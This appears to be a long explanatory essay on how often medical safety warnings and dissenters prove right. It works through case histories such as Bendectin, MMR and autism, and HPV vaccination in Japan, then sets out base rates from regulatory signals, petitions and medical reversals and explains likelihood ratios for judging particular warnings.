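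Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin on 9 June 1983, citing bad publicity and the burden of litigation. It won 30 of 32 American court cases, according to The Independent's *Final ignominy for Australian hero of thalidomide scandal*. The FDA accepted the company's explanation in its *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999), after also reviewing the later evidence. A language model that treats every drug withdrawal as proof that the warning was right would misjudge Bendectin.

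*Bendectin and birth defects* (McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues, 1994) pooled 27 studies and found a relative risk of 0.95 for any malformation (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.04). In a Californian study of 31,564 newborns, three of 58 kinds of defect were significantly more common after Bendectin. About three would be expected by chance at the 5% significance level, which shows why isolated alarms kept appearing.

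Some of the reassurance came from people with a stake in the lawsuits. Brent was a defence witness in four of them, and lists Steven Lamm, a co-author of the pooled analysis, as another defence witness. That is a reason to check the analysis, but many separate teams did the underlying studies, and their results mostly agree.

Withdrawing Bendectin did harm. Neutel and Johansen (1995), in *Measuring Drug Effectiveness by Default*, found that hospital admissions per thousand births for severe vomiting in pregnancy were 37% above their 1980–82 level in 1983 and 50% above it in 1984. They estimated the extra hospital costs through 1987 at $16 million in Canada and $73 million in the United States. Kutcher, Engle and colleagues (2003), in *Bendectin and birth defects. II*, found that the American admission rate doubled while birth defect rates did not fall. *The Leading Concerns of American Women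 with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy* reports a threefold rise in American admissions and no rise in Canada, where the drug combination stayed in use.

These estimates disagree partly because they compare rates before and after 1983, which assumes that nothing else changed. If Canadian women could still get the drug, its withdrawal can't explain much of any rise in Canada. The increase in the United States is better supported, though its size is uncertain.

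In April 2013 the FDA approved the same two ingredients in a delayed-release pill called Diclegis. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *FDA Approves Return of Drug for Morning Sickness* (2013) quotes a doctor who had led a company-funded trial of the pill saying there was "zero question" about its safety. That claim was too strong. Bérard, Sheehy and colleagues, in *Antiemetic use in pregnancy and the risk of major congenital malformations*, later studied 45,623 exposed pregnancies in Quebec and found 7% higher odds of a major malformation (confidence interval 3% to 11%).

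If about 1 baby in 33 has a major defect anyway, a 7% rise would add roughly 2 per 1,000. The interval just overlaps with the one from the pooled studies, so both results could be right if the true effect is very small. The rise could also come from bias, since women who need the drug differ from those who don't. Prescrire's *Doxylamine during pregnancy* (2020) keeps the drug as first choice, at the lowest dose that works, and advises doctors to tell patients about the concern. A language model should give patients the same recommendation and mention the concern.

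### MMR and autism, 1998 to 2010

In February 1998 The Lancet published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues at the Royal Free Hospital in London. It described 12 children with bowel symptoms and developmental disorders, mostly autism. For eight of them, parents or a doctor linked the start of the problems to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they had not proved a link, but Wakefield told a press conference that parents should choose separate vaccines.

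The claim had some of the marks of a serious warning: a leading journal, a respected hospital, distressed parents with consistent stories, and a proposed mechanism in which the vaccine inflamed the bowel and harmful proteins reached the brain. But the study had no comparison group. About nine in ten British children received MMR, so most children with autism would have had the vaccine whatever caused their autism. *Vaccine Safety* adds that the first signs of autism tend to appear at about the age when children get the vaccine, so many parents would see one follow the other by coincidence.

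A study of 498 autistic children in London, published in June 1999, found no jump in cases when Britain introduced MMR and no cluster of diagnoses after vaccination. In November 2002, a Danish study of 537,303 children found a relative risk of 0.92 for autism in vaccinated children (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). A reader should have treated the claim that MMR causes autism as untested in 1998, unlikely from mid-1999, and refuted for practical purposes from the end of 2002. A later Danish study of 657,461 children, which *Paracetamol in pregnancy* cites, found no link even in children at high risk of autism.

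The misconduct came to light later. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported that, before the paper appeared, Wakefield had received £55,000 through lawyers seeking evidence against the vaccine. Lawson puts the eventual total at £435,000. *Vaccine Hesitancy* recounts that ten co-authors retracted the paper's interpretation, also in 2004, but Wakefield refused to join them. After the General Medical Council ruled against Wakefield, the Lancet retracted the whole paper in February 2010. He later lost his licence.

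Estimates of the fall in vaccination depend on which years they compare. Lawson reports that uptake in England and Wales fell from 92% to 79%. *The influence of maternal mental illness on vaccination uptake in children* found a drop from 93% to 87% in a British cohort, but it compared averages over two six-year periods, which smooths out the worst years. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008.

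The clearest evidence that publicity caused part of the fall in MMR uptake comes from Wales. The South Wales Evening Post campaigned against the vaccine for three months, and uptake in its area then fell significantly further than in the surrounding region, according to *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks*. A measles outbreak around Swansea, at the centre of that area, produced about 1,200 reported cases in 2012 and 2013. Many were in teenagers who had missed the vaccine as small children.

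The effect of Wakefield's paper in the United States is harder to establish. About a third of Americans believe that childhood vaccines can cause autism, and US officials have recently supported the idea. But *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism about MMR* notes that earlier studies blaming the paper relied mainly on anecdotes, partly because hardly anyone had polled Americans about MMR before 1998.

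### HPV vaccination in Japan, 2013 to 2022

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer. Japan began paying for HPV vaccination in 2010, and roughly 70% of eligible girls got the vaccine. In March 2013 the newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported on a teenager who had trouble walking and doing arithmetic after the vaccine, and other papers then reported on girls in lasting pain. Japan added the vaccine to its national programme in April, but in June the health ministry suspended its active recommendation while it investigated. Girls could still get the vaccine free, but local authorities stopped urging them to.

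The symptoms were real, some were severe, and nobody knew at first what had caused them. *Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan's current policy* criticizes what came later but describes the temporary suspension as an understandable precaution. In June 2013 a model could fairly have called this an unconfirmed signal.

Investigators lacked a count of how many unvaccinated girls had the same symptoms. The city of Nagoya surveyed young women in 2015 and received nearly 30,000 replies about 24 symptoms. *No association between HPV vaccine and reported post-vaccination symptoms in Japanese young women* (2018) reports that vaccinated women were no more likely to have had them than the unvaccinated. Fewer than half of those asked replied, which is a real weakness. But after two years of frightening news, vaccinated women with symptoms were probably especially keen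 to answer, which would have made the vaccine look worse.

The ministry did not resume its recommendation until 2022. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* reports that coverage fell below 1% within a year of the suspension and had recovered only to an estimated 39% for one dose by 2024.

Simms and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the harm in The Lancet Public Health in 2020. They predicted that Japan's loss of HPV vaccination from 2013 to 2019 would cause 24,600 to 27,300 extra cases of cervical cancer and 5,000 to 5,700 extra deaths. These figures cover the whole lifetimes of women born between 1994 and 2007, most of whom are still too young to have developed the disease. The researchers simulated infection, screening and cancer under actual vaccination coverage and under coverage that stayed at about 70%, assuming that protection lasts for life.

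Later vaccination or better screening could prevent some of these deaths. In the model, a prompt catch-up programme could avert more than half of them. Some evidence already supports the rest of the prediction. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension of the Governmental Recommendation* reports rising infection with the two most dangerous HPV types, and more abnormal screening results at ages 20 and 21, among women who missed the vaccine.

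### HIV denial in South Africa, 1999 to 2008

In 1987 Peter Duesberg, a virologist at Berkeley, argued that HIV was harmless. He later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first medicine against the virus. His criticism of AZT had some basis, because the drug could be toxic and a large trial in 1994 found that starting it early did not help people live longer.

Haemophilia provided a direct test of whether HIV causes AIDS. Some British patients had caught HIV from contaminated clotting products, while others with the same disease and the same treatment had not. In September 1995 researchers reported that about 8 in 1,000 uninfected patients with severe haemophilia died each year, compared with 81 in 1,000 infected ones, a difference that recreational drugs could not explain. In 1996 doctors began combining drugs that attack HIV, and American AIDS deaths fell by almost half in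 a year.

The evidence had refuted the theory well before Thabo Mbeki, who became South Africa's president in June 1999, took it up. *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance* traces Mbeki's interest to a newspaper article by a magistrate with no scientific training. Mbeki put Duesberg on an advisory panel in 2000. That July, more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes AIDS. Mbeki's government still resisted giving pregnant women nevirapine, a cheap drug that roughly halved transmission to their babies, until the Constitutional Court ordered it to in 2002. The government approved a national treatment plan in late 2003, but the rollout was slow.

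*The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* summarizes the most quoted estimate of the harm. Researchers at Harvard estimated in 2008 that more than 330,000 people died between 2000 and 2005 for lack of treatment, and that 35,000 babies were born with HIV. They compared the number of people who received antiretroviral drugs with the number they thought South Africa could have reached, using Botswana and Namibia as guides. They assumed that it could have treated half of those in need by 2005.

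The researchers derived the figure of 330,000 lives from an estimate that people who went untreated lost 2.2 million years of life, or about 6.7 years each. The figure therefore counts people who died several years early, and it would be larger if treatment added less time than that and smaller if it added more. It also assumes that the government's beliefs, not money or a shortage of clinics, caused the whole gap. That is more convincing for nevirapine, which the manufacturer had offered free, than for lifelong treatment, which was very expensive until prices collapsed in 2001.

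Nicoli Nattrass, an economist in Cape Town, compared the rest of South Africa with the Western Cape, a province that had defied national policy and provided the drugs earlier. Nattrass calculated that the country would have avoided about 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007 if the other provinces had kept pace. *Conspiracy beliefs and knowledge about HIV origins among adolescents in Soweto* cites the same figure for infections. The Western Cape was richer than most provinces, so this comparison may overstate what the others could have done. Still, the estimates based on two different benchmarks are similar, and "hundreds of thousands of early deaths" is a fair summary.

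### Hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin for COVID-19

Hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, became a proposed COVID-19 treatment in March 2020 after a French study reported that it cleared the virus faster. The study had 36 patients, was not randomized, and left out six treated patients, of whom three had gone into intensive care and one had died. The FDA authorized emergency use on 28 March, so for a while the claim that the drug worked was hardly medical dissent.

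RECOVERY, a British trial, showed in June 2020 that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Of 1,561 people randomly assigned to the drug, 27.0% died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of 3,155 who received usual care. The FDA revoked the drug's emergency authorization ten days after the trial's leaders announced the result.

On 22 May 2020, The Lancet published a study, said to cover 96,000 COVID-19 patients, which reported that hydroxychloroquine greatly increased deaths. The World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug. Outside researchers then found impossible numbers in the data, the company that supplied the data refused an audit, and the journal retracted the paper on 4 June. People who distrusted the medical establishment were right about the paper, although they were wrong to believe that the drug worked against COVID-19.

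The claim that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, treats Covid-19 lasted longer. In April 2020 Australian researchers showed that the drug stopped the virus in a lab dish, at concentrations far above those that normal doses produce in the blood. Small trials then reported large benefits, and pooled analyses in 2021 suggested that the drug cut deaths by more than half. Much of this apparent benefit came from one Egyptian trial, which a preprint site withdrew in July 2021 after a student found copied text and signs of fabricated data. Without this and other suspect trials, the pooled results no longer showed a survival benefit.

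The large trials came later. TOGETHER, in Brazil, gave 1,358 outpatients ivermectin or a placebo. In the ivermectin group, 14.7% needed hospital care or a long emergency visit, against 16.3% on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two American trials, one with a higher dose, found that ivermectin did not speed recovery. A British trial found that people on ivermectin felt better about two days sooner, but the trial had no placebo, so knowing they had the drug may have affected how they felt. They were no less likely to go to hospital.

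Until mid-2021, an honest answer about ivermectin for COVID-19 was that it was unproven and the positive trials looked poor. From March 2022, an honest answer was that a good trial had found no meaningful benefit.

Nobody has a reliable death toll for either drug. In January 2024 a French team estimated that hydroxychloroquine had killed about 17,000 hospital patients in six countries during the first wave. The team multiplied the number of COVID-19 deaths in hospital by the share of patients who took the drug and by an 11% increase in the risk of death, taken from pooled trials. The journal retracted the paper that August, mainly because the data on how many patients had taken the drug were unreliable. The 11% was also shaky, because it came largely from the RECOVERY trial, which used high doses and whose own result was compatible with no effect on deaths. Models should not repeat the 17,000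 figure, even when arguing against the drug.

### The 1995 pill alarm, a true warning badly communicated

On 18 October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned doctors that contraceptive pills containing desogestrel or gestodene, known as third-generation pills, carried about twice as high a risk of blood clots in the veins as older pills. The committee relied on three studies that had not yet been published. About 1.5 million British women were taking these pills, and many heard the news from television before their doctors received the committee's letter.

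The warning was correct, though for a few years the evidence seemed to depend on who funded the research. By the end of 1998, three major studies without industry money had found the higher risk and three sponsored ones had not, according to *A Tale as Old as Time*. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths Attributable to the Use of Combined Oral Contraceptives in France* reports that later research confirmed the risk.

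Most women heard that the risk of a clot had doubled, but not what the original risk was. The figures at the time were about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women on older pills, 25 to 30 on the newer ones, and 60 in pregnancy. A woman who stopped taking the pill because she was frightened, and then became pregnant, had raised her risk of a clot. The committee had advised women not to stop partway through a packet.

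Abortions in England and Wales rose from 154,315 in 1995 to 167,916 in 1996. The usual estimate of the harm, about 13,600 extra abortions, is the difference between these figures, which assumes that the number would otherwise have stayed level. That assumption is reasonable for 1996, since abortions had been falling slowly for several years, but they rose further in 1997 and 1998, so something else may also have been increasing them.

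On the figures of the time, moving all 1.5 million women to older pills would have prevented about 150 to 225 clots a year, few of them fatal. A European review in 2013 estimated higher rates, 5 to 7 clots per 10,000 women on older pills and 9 to 12 on newer ones, which raises the number prevented to roughly 300 to 1,000. The benefit of switching was therefore larger than critics of the alarm supposed. Women could have switched without the unwanted pregnancies if they had been told to ask about changing to an older pill and to keep taking their current one until they changed.

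France later had the opposite problem. The official product information listed the risk, but few users knew of it and doctors tended to underestimate it. In December 2012 a young woman who had suffered a stroke while taking a third-generation pill sued the manufacturer and the French medicines agency, and the public reacted with outrage.

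## How often medical dissenters turn out to be right

The share of medical warnings that prove right runs from about one in nine to nearly four in five, depending on which warnings one counts. A base rate is the share of claims in a defined group, called the reference class, that prove true. A model given the claim "this drug damages the liver" could compare it with signals that regulators chose to assess, with petitions from the public, or with suspicions in medical journals. The base rates for these classes differ partly because each class has its own test of whether a claim was right.

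| Claims counted | Right | Total | Share | Test of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals before the EMA's safety committee, 2012–2016 | 101 | 172 | 59% | The label changed |
| Signals on the FDA's public list, 2008–2019 | 322 | 413 | 78% | The FDA took some action |
| Petitions to the FDA from outside industry, 2001–2013 | 23 | 204 | 11% | The FDA granted a substantive request |
| New signals in data-mining papers, 2017–2021 | 0 | 56 | Unknown | A later study confirmed the link |
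| Published case reports of suspected reactions | 3 | 63 | Unknown | A controlled study supported the link |
| Established practices in general-journal trials, 2003–2017 | 396 | 1,644 | 24% | The practice did no better than older or lesser care |
| Established practices in cancer-journal trials, 2009–2018 | 64 | 495 | 13% | The practice did no better than older or lesser care |
| Drugs that David Graham named in 2004 | 2 | 5 | 40% | The drug left the US market over safety |

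### Signals that regulators assess

The EMA's safety committee assessed 300 signals between September 2012 and May 2016. Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues (2018) analysed 172 of them in *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*. The committee updated the label for 101 of these and closed the other 71 with no action beyond routine monitoring. The study left out the remaining 128 signals: 94 had moved into other regulatory procedures, 20 had led to some action other than a label update, four were still open, and the researchers could not retrieve a full assessment for ten.

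That gives 59%, but the share depends heavily on how the excluded signals are counted. If the 20 other actions count as successes and all 108 signals with an unknown outcome were false, the share falls to 121 of 300, or 40%. If all 108 were true, it rises to 76%. The 94 that went into other procedures were probably not the weak ones, since regulators have little reason to widen a review without evidence of a problem.

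A label update can also confirm a smaller risk than the dissenter claimed. Most of the 101 updates revised the list of side effects, and skin disorders were the most common subject among the 172 signals. Adding a rash to a drug's label does not show that the drug was too dangerous to sell.

The FDA's figure is higher, at 78%. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) traced 603 potential signals that the agency had listed from its database of spontaneous reports. By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413, and 322 of those had led to action, nearly always a label change. The FDA's count includes any kind of action, but this explains only a little of the gap, since adding the EMA's 20 other actions to the numerator and denominator of its ratio gives 63%. The two agencies may differ in what they call a signal.

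Both figures describe suspicions that had already passed considerable screening. Of the 1,201 potential signals that EMA staff examined in 2025, at most about 33, or fewer than 3%, reached the committee as confirmed signals. Many of the rest may have concerned reactions already on the label, so they were not necessarily false. Still, a suspicion can move from a group in which fewer than 3% advance to one in which 59% end in a label change, without any change in how harmful the drug is.

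### Petitions to the FDA

Anyone can petition the FDA to act on a medicine. Manufacturers file most of the petitions, often to delay competitors. Chen, Yang and colleagues reviewed 1,915 petitions from 2001 to 2013 in *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety* (2016). They found that 346 came from individuals, non-profits and others outside industry. By March 2016 the FDA had decided 204 of these. It granted five in full and 18 in part with a substantive result, such as a new warning.

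Twenty-three successes in 204 decisions is 11.3%. The paper reports 12.7%, apparently because it counts 178 denials, which would leave 26 successes. But its detailed breakdown lists 160 outright denials and 21 in which the FDA granted only something trivial, such as forwarding a comment. Those 181 denials and the 23 successes add up to 204.

The 11% success rate is a poor guide to warnings about medicines. Six of the 23 successful petitions were not about drugs, and four of those six asked the FDA to allow health claims for nuts, barley, oats or vitamin D. The other 17 came from 130 petitions about drugs. If the FDA decided drug petitions at the same pace as the rest, it had answered about 77 of the 130, which would put the success rate for drug petitions near 22%. But the 17 successes include a request for earlier access to experimental hepatitis C drugs, which was not a warning.

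A petitioner can also be right about a harm and still lose, because they have to persuade the agency to take a specific action. The FDA appeared to accept that nefazodone, an antidepressant, could injure the liver, but it denied a petition about the drug because it judged that the benefit justified a low risk. It denied eight petitions because events, or its own actions, had made the request moot. A petitioner could therefore be counted as a failure even when the agency had already acted on the warning.

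Slow decisions distort the count too. Three petitions from 2005 about tramadol, an opioid painkiller, won a partial grant only in March 2016, so anyone counting a year earlier would have left them out. A partial grant can also overstate the petitioner's success. A 2005 petition to withdraw certain COX-2 inhibitors counts as a success, although celecoxib is still on sale.

### Suspicions that nobody follows up

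Anyone with an internet connection can use the regulators' method of searching for drugs and events that appear together unusually often. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) collected published papers that had used it to report suspected new reactions. They found 56 such reactions to 24 drugs and looked for later studies that had tested them.

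Nobody had confirmed any of the signals. One later study found no link between certain antivirals and miscarriage, contradicting one of them. The original papers had still collected a median of seven citations, so a model that treats citations as confirmation would be badly wrong about these signals.

This doesn't show that the hit rate is zero, because almost nobody had checked. The same group had earlier followed 63 published case reports. Almost six years after publication, 52 had received no detailed evaluation, and controlled studies had supported three. That is 5% of all the reports, or 27% of the 11 evaluated. If all 52 unevaluated reports were also correct, the share would be 87%. The 27% is probably too high for the whole group, because researchers have more reason to test a suspicion that already looks plausible.

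Without other evidence, data-mining papers warrant less initial confidence than a careful case report. Loke and colleagues point out that a researcher can run hundreds of comparisons quickly and without a hypothesis. If a researcher runs 400 comparisons on a harmless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 20 signals should appear by chance.

A second database can help to weed these out, but few researchers use one. The editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* introduces nine studies of this kind. All nine used the FDA's reports, and only one added another country's. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked American reports against European ones. That is better, although a scare that spreads between America and Europe can raise reporting in both places.

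### Standard treatments that fail a trial

Someone who says a standard treatment is useless is a different kind of dissenter. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched JAMA and The Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 randomized trials of a medical practice, 415 of which looked like medical reversals. They dropped 19 that systematic reviews contradicted, leaving 396.

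This is 24% of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices. The paper gives the share as 13% because it also counts 1,373 trials of new treatments, which doctors had not yet adopted and so could not "reverse".

The same correction matters more in cancer medicine. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals in 1,542 trials, or 4%, but two thirds of those trials tested new treatments. Among the 495 trials of established practices, the share is 13%. The 4% therefore can't support their suggestion that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them. The failed practices had been in use for a median of at least nine years.

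Some of the 396 general reversals are also uncertain. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no systematic review. Counting only the confirmed ones lowers the 24% to 13%. One item on the list is regular mammograms for women in their forties. The trial behind it estimated 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with a confidence interval from 34% fewer to 4% more. That result was not statistically significant, but it falls far short of showing that screening fails. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening every two years from the age of 40.

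The 24% figure can't be generalized to all of medicine, because researchers tend to run trials where they have doubts and leading journals favor surprising results. No one would run a trial that withheld insulin from patients with type 1 diabetes, for example. The figure is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a standard treatment doesn't work when specialists already doubt it enough to test it, but it is too high for a treatment that has passed several good trials.

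It gives no support to rejected cures either, and 53 of the 396 failed practices were themselves vitamins, supplements or foods.

### Why most withdrawals began with case reports

Onakpoya and colleagues classified the evidence behind 462 drug withdrawals. For 330 (71%), case reports were the best evidence available before the drug came off the market. Randomized trials were the best evidence for 27, and systematic reviews for six.

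The 71% is the share of withdrawn drugs for which the warnings began with case reports, but advocates could easily misquote it as the share of case reports that are right. To learn how often case reports are right, the researchers would have had to start with all case reports of serious reactions, including the thousands that were never confirmed, rather than with withdrawn drugs, and count how many proved correct.

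Suppose each of the 330 withdrawals began with one case report. If doctors had published 1,000 such reports in all, 33% of them would have led to a withdrawal. If they had published 100,000, the share would be 0.3%, but the 71% figure would be the same in both cases.

The figure does justify the weaker conclusion that a model shouldn't dismiss a warning merely because only case reports support it. Most of the warnings that ended in withdrawal once had no other support. This is less true of newer drugs. Case reports were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn products launched in the 1950s, but for nine of the 26 (35%) launched from 2000 to 2008.

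The median time from first report to withdrawal was six years overall and three years for drugs launched after 1960. Both figures cover only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so they don't show how long a warning must go unconfirmed before a patient can safely disregard it.

### David Graham's five drugs

One way to avoid missing the failures is to follow every prediction a dissenter made in public on a single day. On 18 November 2004 Graham, the FDA safety officer who had estimated the harm from rofecoxib, told the Senate Finance Committee that at least five other drugs needed "to be looked at quite seriously". A senator asked for their names. The next day the FDA declared all five "safe and effective", according to Time (2004), and Knight Ridder's *Experts weigh the safety of using 5 prescriptions* reported that the manufacturers defended them too.

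On 7 April 2005, less than five months after Graham's warning, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw the painkiller valdecoxib (Bextra). Graham had called the evidence on it disturbing and stressed that it was related to rofecoxib. The FDA cited heart risks in short-term use and a lack of long-term data, but according to an internal memo, it also relied on life-threatening skin reactions and the lack of any demonstrated advantage over similar drugs.

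Graham argued that sibutramine (Meridia), a weight-loss drug, raised blood pressure and the risk of stroke, and that most patients stopped taking it too soon to lose useful weight. A trial called SCOUT later found more heart attacks and strokes on the drug than on placebo. In October 2010, six years after Graham's warning, the FDA recommended against using the drug and asked its maker to withdraw it (FDA 2010). MDedge reported that most SCOUT patients had heart disease or diabetes and would not have qualified for the drug under its American label. But the FDA concluded that the trial and other data raised doubts about the drug's safety for everyone.

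Isotretinoin (Accutane), a drug for severe acne, is harder to score because nobody disputed the harm. Graham put the risk of a birth defect at 20% to 25% if a woman took it while pregnant, and complained that the FDA had refused to restrict its distribution. In 2005 the agency approved a compulsory registry with pregnancy tests, which was much closer to what he wanted. Roche stopped selling the Accutane brand in the United States in 2009, citing generic competition and the cost of lawsuits. Generic versions remain on sale, so a model that searched for "Accutane discontinued" might wrongly record a safety withdrawal.

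Graham said salmeterol (Serevent), an asthma inhaler, made patients more likely to die of asthma. The drug already carried a boxed warning about this risk. In the trial that led to the warning, 13 of about 13,000 patients on salmeterol died of asthma, compared with three of a similar number on placebo. The FDA said in 2010 that asthma patients should not use such drugs without a second medicine to control the disease, usually an inhaled steroid. Large trials then found no clear increase in serious asthma events when patients took both medicines, and in 2017 the agency removed the boxed warning from inhalers that combine the two. Graham was right about salmeterol taken alone, but a patient who stopped using a combined inhaler because of his warning would have made a mistake.

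The fifth drug, rosuvastatin (Crestor), lowers cholesterol. Graham said it caused acute kidney failure and carried a higher risk of severe muscle injury than other statins. It is still on sale and very widely used. In a trial of 17,802 people published in 2008, it nearly halved major cardiovascular events with no significant excess of muscle or kidney disorders. The label warns of both problems, especially at the highest dose, so Graham's concern had some basis, but it has not held up as a reason to question whether the drug belonged on the market.

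Two of the five drugs left the market for safety reasons. Graham was right about four if being right means that the harm was real and that regulators at some point restricted the drug's use because of it. He said that the drugs needed a serious look, and by that standard he could claim to have been right about all five. Someone who wants to praise or discredit him can choose the standard afterwards, as can a language model that has read only one side's account.

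Five drugs are also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from his warnings, two successes would be compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from 5% to 85%.

Graham gave a longer record in his written testimony. Over 20 years he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs, and only two were still on the market, isotretinoin and the arthritis drug leflunomide (Arava). Leflunomide is still sold today, with a boxed warning about liver damage. Ten out of 12 is impressive, and unlike most dissenters he reported how many recommendations he had made in total. But he was counting his own successes, and he had helped cause some of them from inside the agency. His record is useful evidence about warnings from a drug safety specialist with access to the data, but very weak evidence about warnings from people who merely compare themselves to him.

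### Public Citizen's tally

The consumer group Public Citizen has campaigned against unsafe drugs since 1971, for most of that time under the physician Sidney Wolfe. When Wolfe died in 2024, the group's president credited him with helping to remove 28 medicines from the market, limit the use of 10 more and add strong warnings to dozens of others, according to Pink Sheet's *Sidney Wolfe, Iconic Advocate For Drug Safety, Dies At 86*. There is no matching total of the drugs he tried to remove, limit or label, so the 28 removals could be most of those he sought or fewer than a tenth of them.

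Wolfe's votes on an FDA advisory committee from 2008 to 2012 show why the total matters. He voted against approval in 14 of the 16 drug approval votes he took part in. A critic who objects to nearly every drug will have objected to nearly all those that later fail, even if his judgment is poor. The 16 votes would test Wolfe's judgment more fairly than the 28 removals, because the committee recorded each vote before anyone knew the outcome.

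He did not oppose every drug. A former colleague recalled that when *60 Minutes* asked for his view of a critical story about one product, he said the science did not support the story. The record should also include cases like that, which a list of removals leaves out.

Wolfe, in *Testimony on the U.S. Drug Safety System*, listed 13 drugs on which he said the FDA had made serious mistakes. Most had already left the market or faced tight restrictions, so the list could hardly show how often he was wrong. The exception was rosuvastatin, on which he took a position before the outcome was clear. He cited seven cases of severe muscle damage in the trials before approval, and said no other statin had produced any at that stage. As with Graham's warning, regulators did not come to agree with him.

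In the same testimony, Wolfe described a Public Citizen survey in which 53 FDA physicians reported 27 cases where the agency approved a drug that a reviewer had thought too dangerous to approve. Following all 27 drugs would show how often expert dissent inside the FDA proves right, but Wolfe did not report what happened to them.

The records of different dissenters overlap as well. Public Citizen counts valdecoxib, sibutramine and the diabetes drug troglitazone among Wolfe's successes. Graham had warned about the first two, and he credits his own research with removing troglitazone. Sibutramine is also one of the 23 successful petitions. Adding these records together would count the same withdrawals two or three times and make dissent look more reliable than it is.

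### Remembered winners

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible. Successful warnings stay visible because they lead to withdrawals, court cases and films, while most failed ones are forgotten. Far more people have heard of thalidomide than of Bendectin. A language model learns from what people write, so its training data probably overrepresents successful warnings, at least for older drugs. A few notorious false claims, such as the claim that MMR causes autism, may well be overrepresented too.

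Loke and colleagues describe two attempts to validate the data-mining method. One team began with randomly selected drugs, compared 125 suspected effects with the results of systematic reviews, and found that the signals matched the reviews only weakly. Another team chose 15 pairs of drug and reaction that had already led to regulatory action in Europe, and found that the signals agreed well with observational studies. A method will look good if researchers test it mainly on cases where the harm is already established.

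William McBride was right about thalidomide but wrong about Bendectin, and he committed fraud. Someone who knew only part of this record would have misjudged the rest. A single famous success should raise a model's estimate of a dissenter's reliability only a little, and much less than a complete record would.

### Regulators as judges of the truth

Most of the counts above treat a warning as right if a regulator acted on it. This is convenient because regulators publish dated decisions, but they sometimes act needlessly and sometimes fail to act when they should. Of the 462 withdrawn products that Onakpoya and colleagues identified, 179 were withdrawn in only one country. Some of those may not have been sold anywhere else. For the others, either one regulator withdrew a drug needlessly or the rest kept a harmful one, unless local conditions justified different decisions.

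Published research often fails to support regulators' decisions. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* examined the signals that the FDA listed in 2014 and 2015. It found relevant studies for 57 resolved signals, but at least one study supported the agency's action for only 17 of them. Sentinel, the FDA's system for checking drug risks in insurance and medical records, had relevant results for four signals and supported none of the actions. The other 40 decisions were not necessarily wrong, because the FDA may have had good evidence that it did not publish. But a test of a model that uses those decisions as its answer key will include some errors.

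A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let t be the share of signals that are true, s the share of true signals that lead to a label change, and f the share of false ones that do. The observed share is then ts + (1 − t)f, which rearranges to

t = (observed − f) / (s − f).

Of the EMA committee signals analysed, 59% led to a label change. If regulators change the label for 90% of true signals and 30% of false ones, about 48% of the signals are true. If they change it for 70% of true signals and 5% of false ones, about 83% are. Nobody knows the real rates, so a language model can accurately report 59% as the share of signals that led to a label change, but reporting it as the chance that a signal is true would imply more precision than the evidence allows.

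### Claims on social media

None of these counts covers warnings that circulate on social media, and those would be difficult to count. A post that calls a drug "poison" is too vague to check. When a thousand people repeat one rumour, it is unclear whether to count one claim or a thousand. Platforms also tend to show users the posts that get the strongest reactions, so the posts people see are far from a random sample. Early supporters of a warning say so loudly if it comes true, but seldom correct it if it fails.

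There is still some reason to expect that posts offering no evidence are rarely right. A thousand medicines and a thousand possible illnesses make a million pairs, and in most of them the medicine does not cause the illness. A post may not have passed any filter, whereas case reports, petitions and official signals have all passed at least one, even if it was only a doctor's decision to write something down.

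Many posts repeat a claim that began somewhere else, and it is better to judge them by the record of claims like the original. For example, 78% of resolved signals on the FDA's list led to some action, and that rate applies to a video about a listed signal however frightening the video is. If the video cites only a raw number of reports, no available count shows how often such claims turn out to be right. The model should then say that the base rate is unknown and assess the evidence for the particular claim.

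## Signs that separate a sound warning from a false one

A model can start from a base rate, but to judge a particular warning it has to identify which of the warning's features are more common in warnings that prove right than in those that prove wrong.

A likelihood ratio measures how well a feature separates true claims from false ones. It is the share of true claims that have the feature, divided by the share of false claims that have it. The ratio multiplies a claim's odds of being true, not its percentage chance. A claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4, so a feature with a ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

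### Features that predicted a label change

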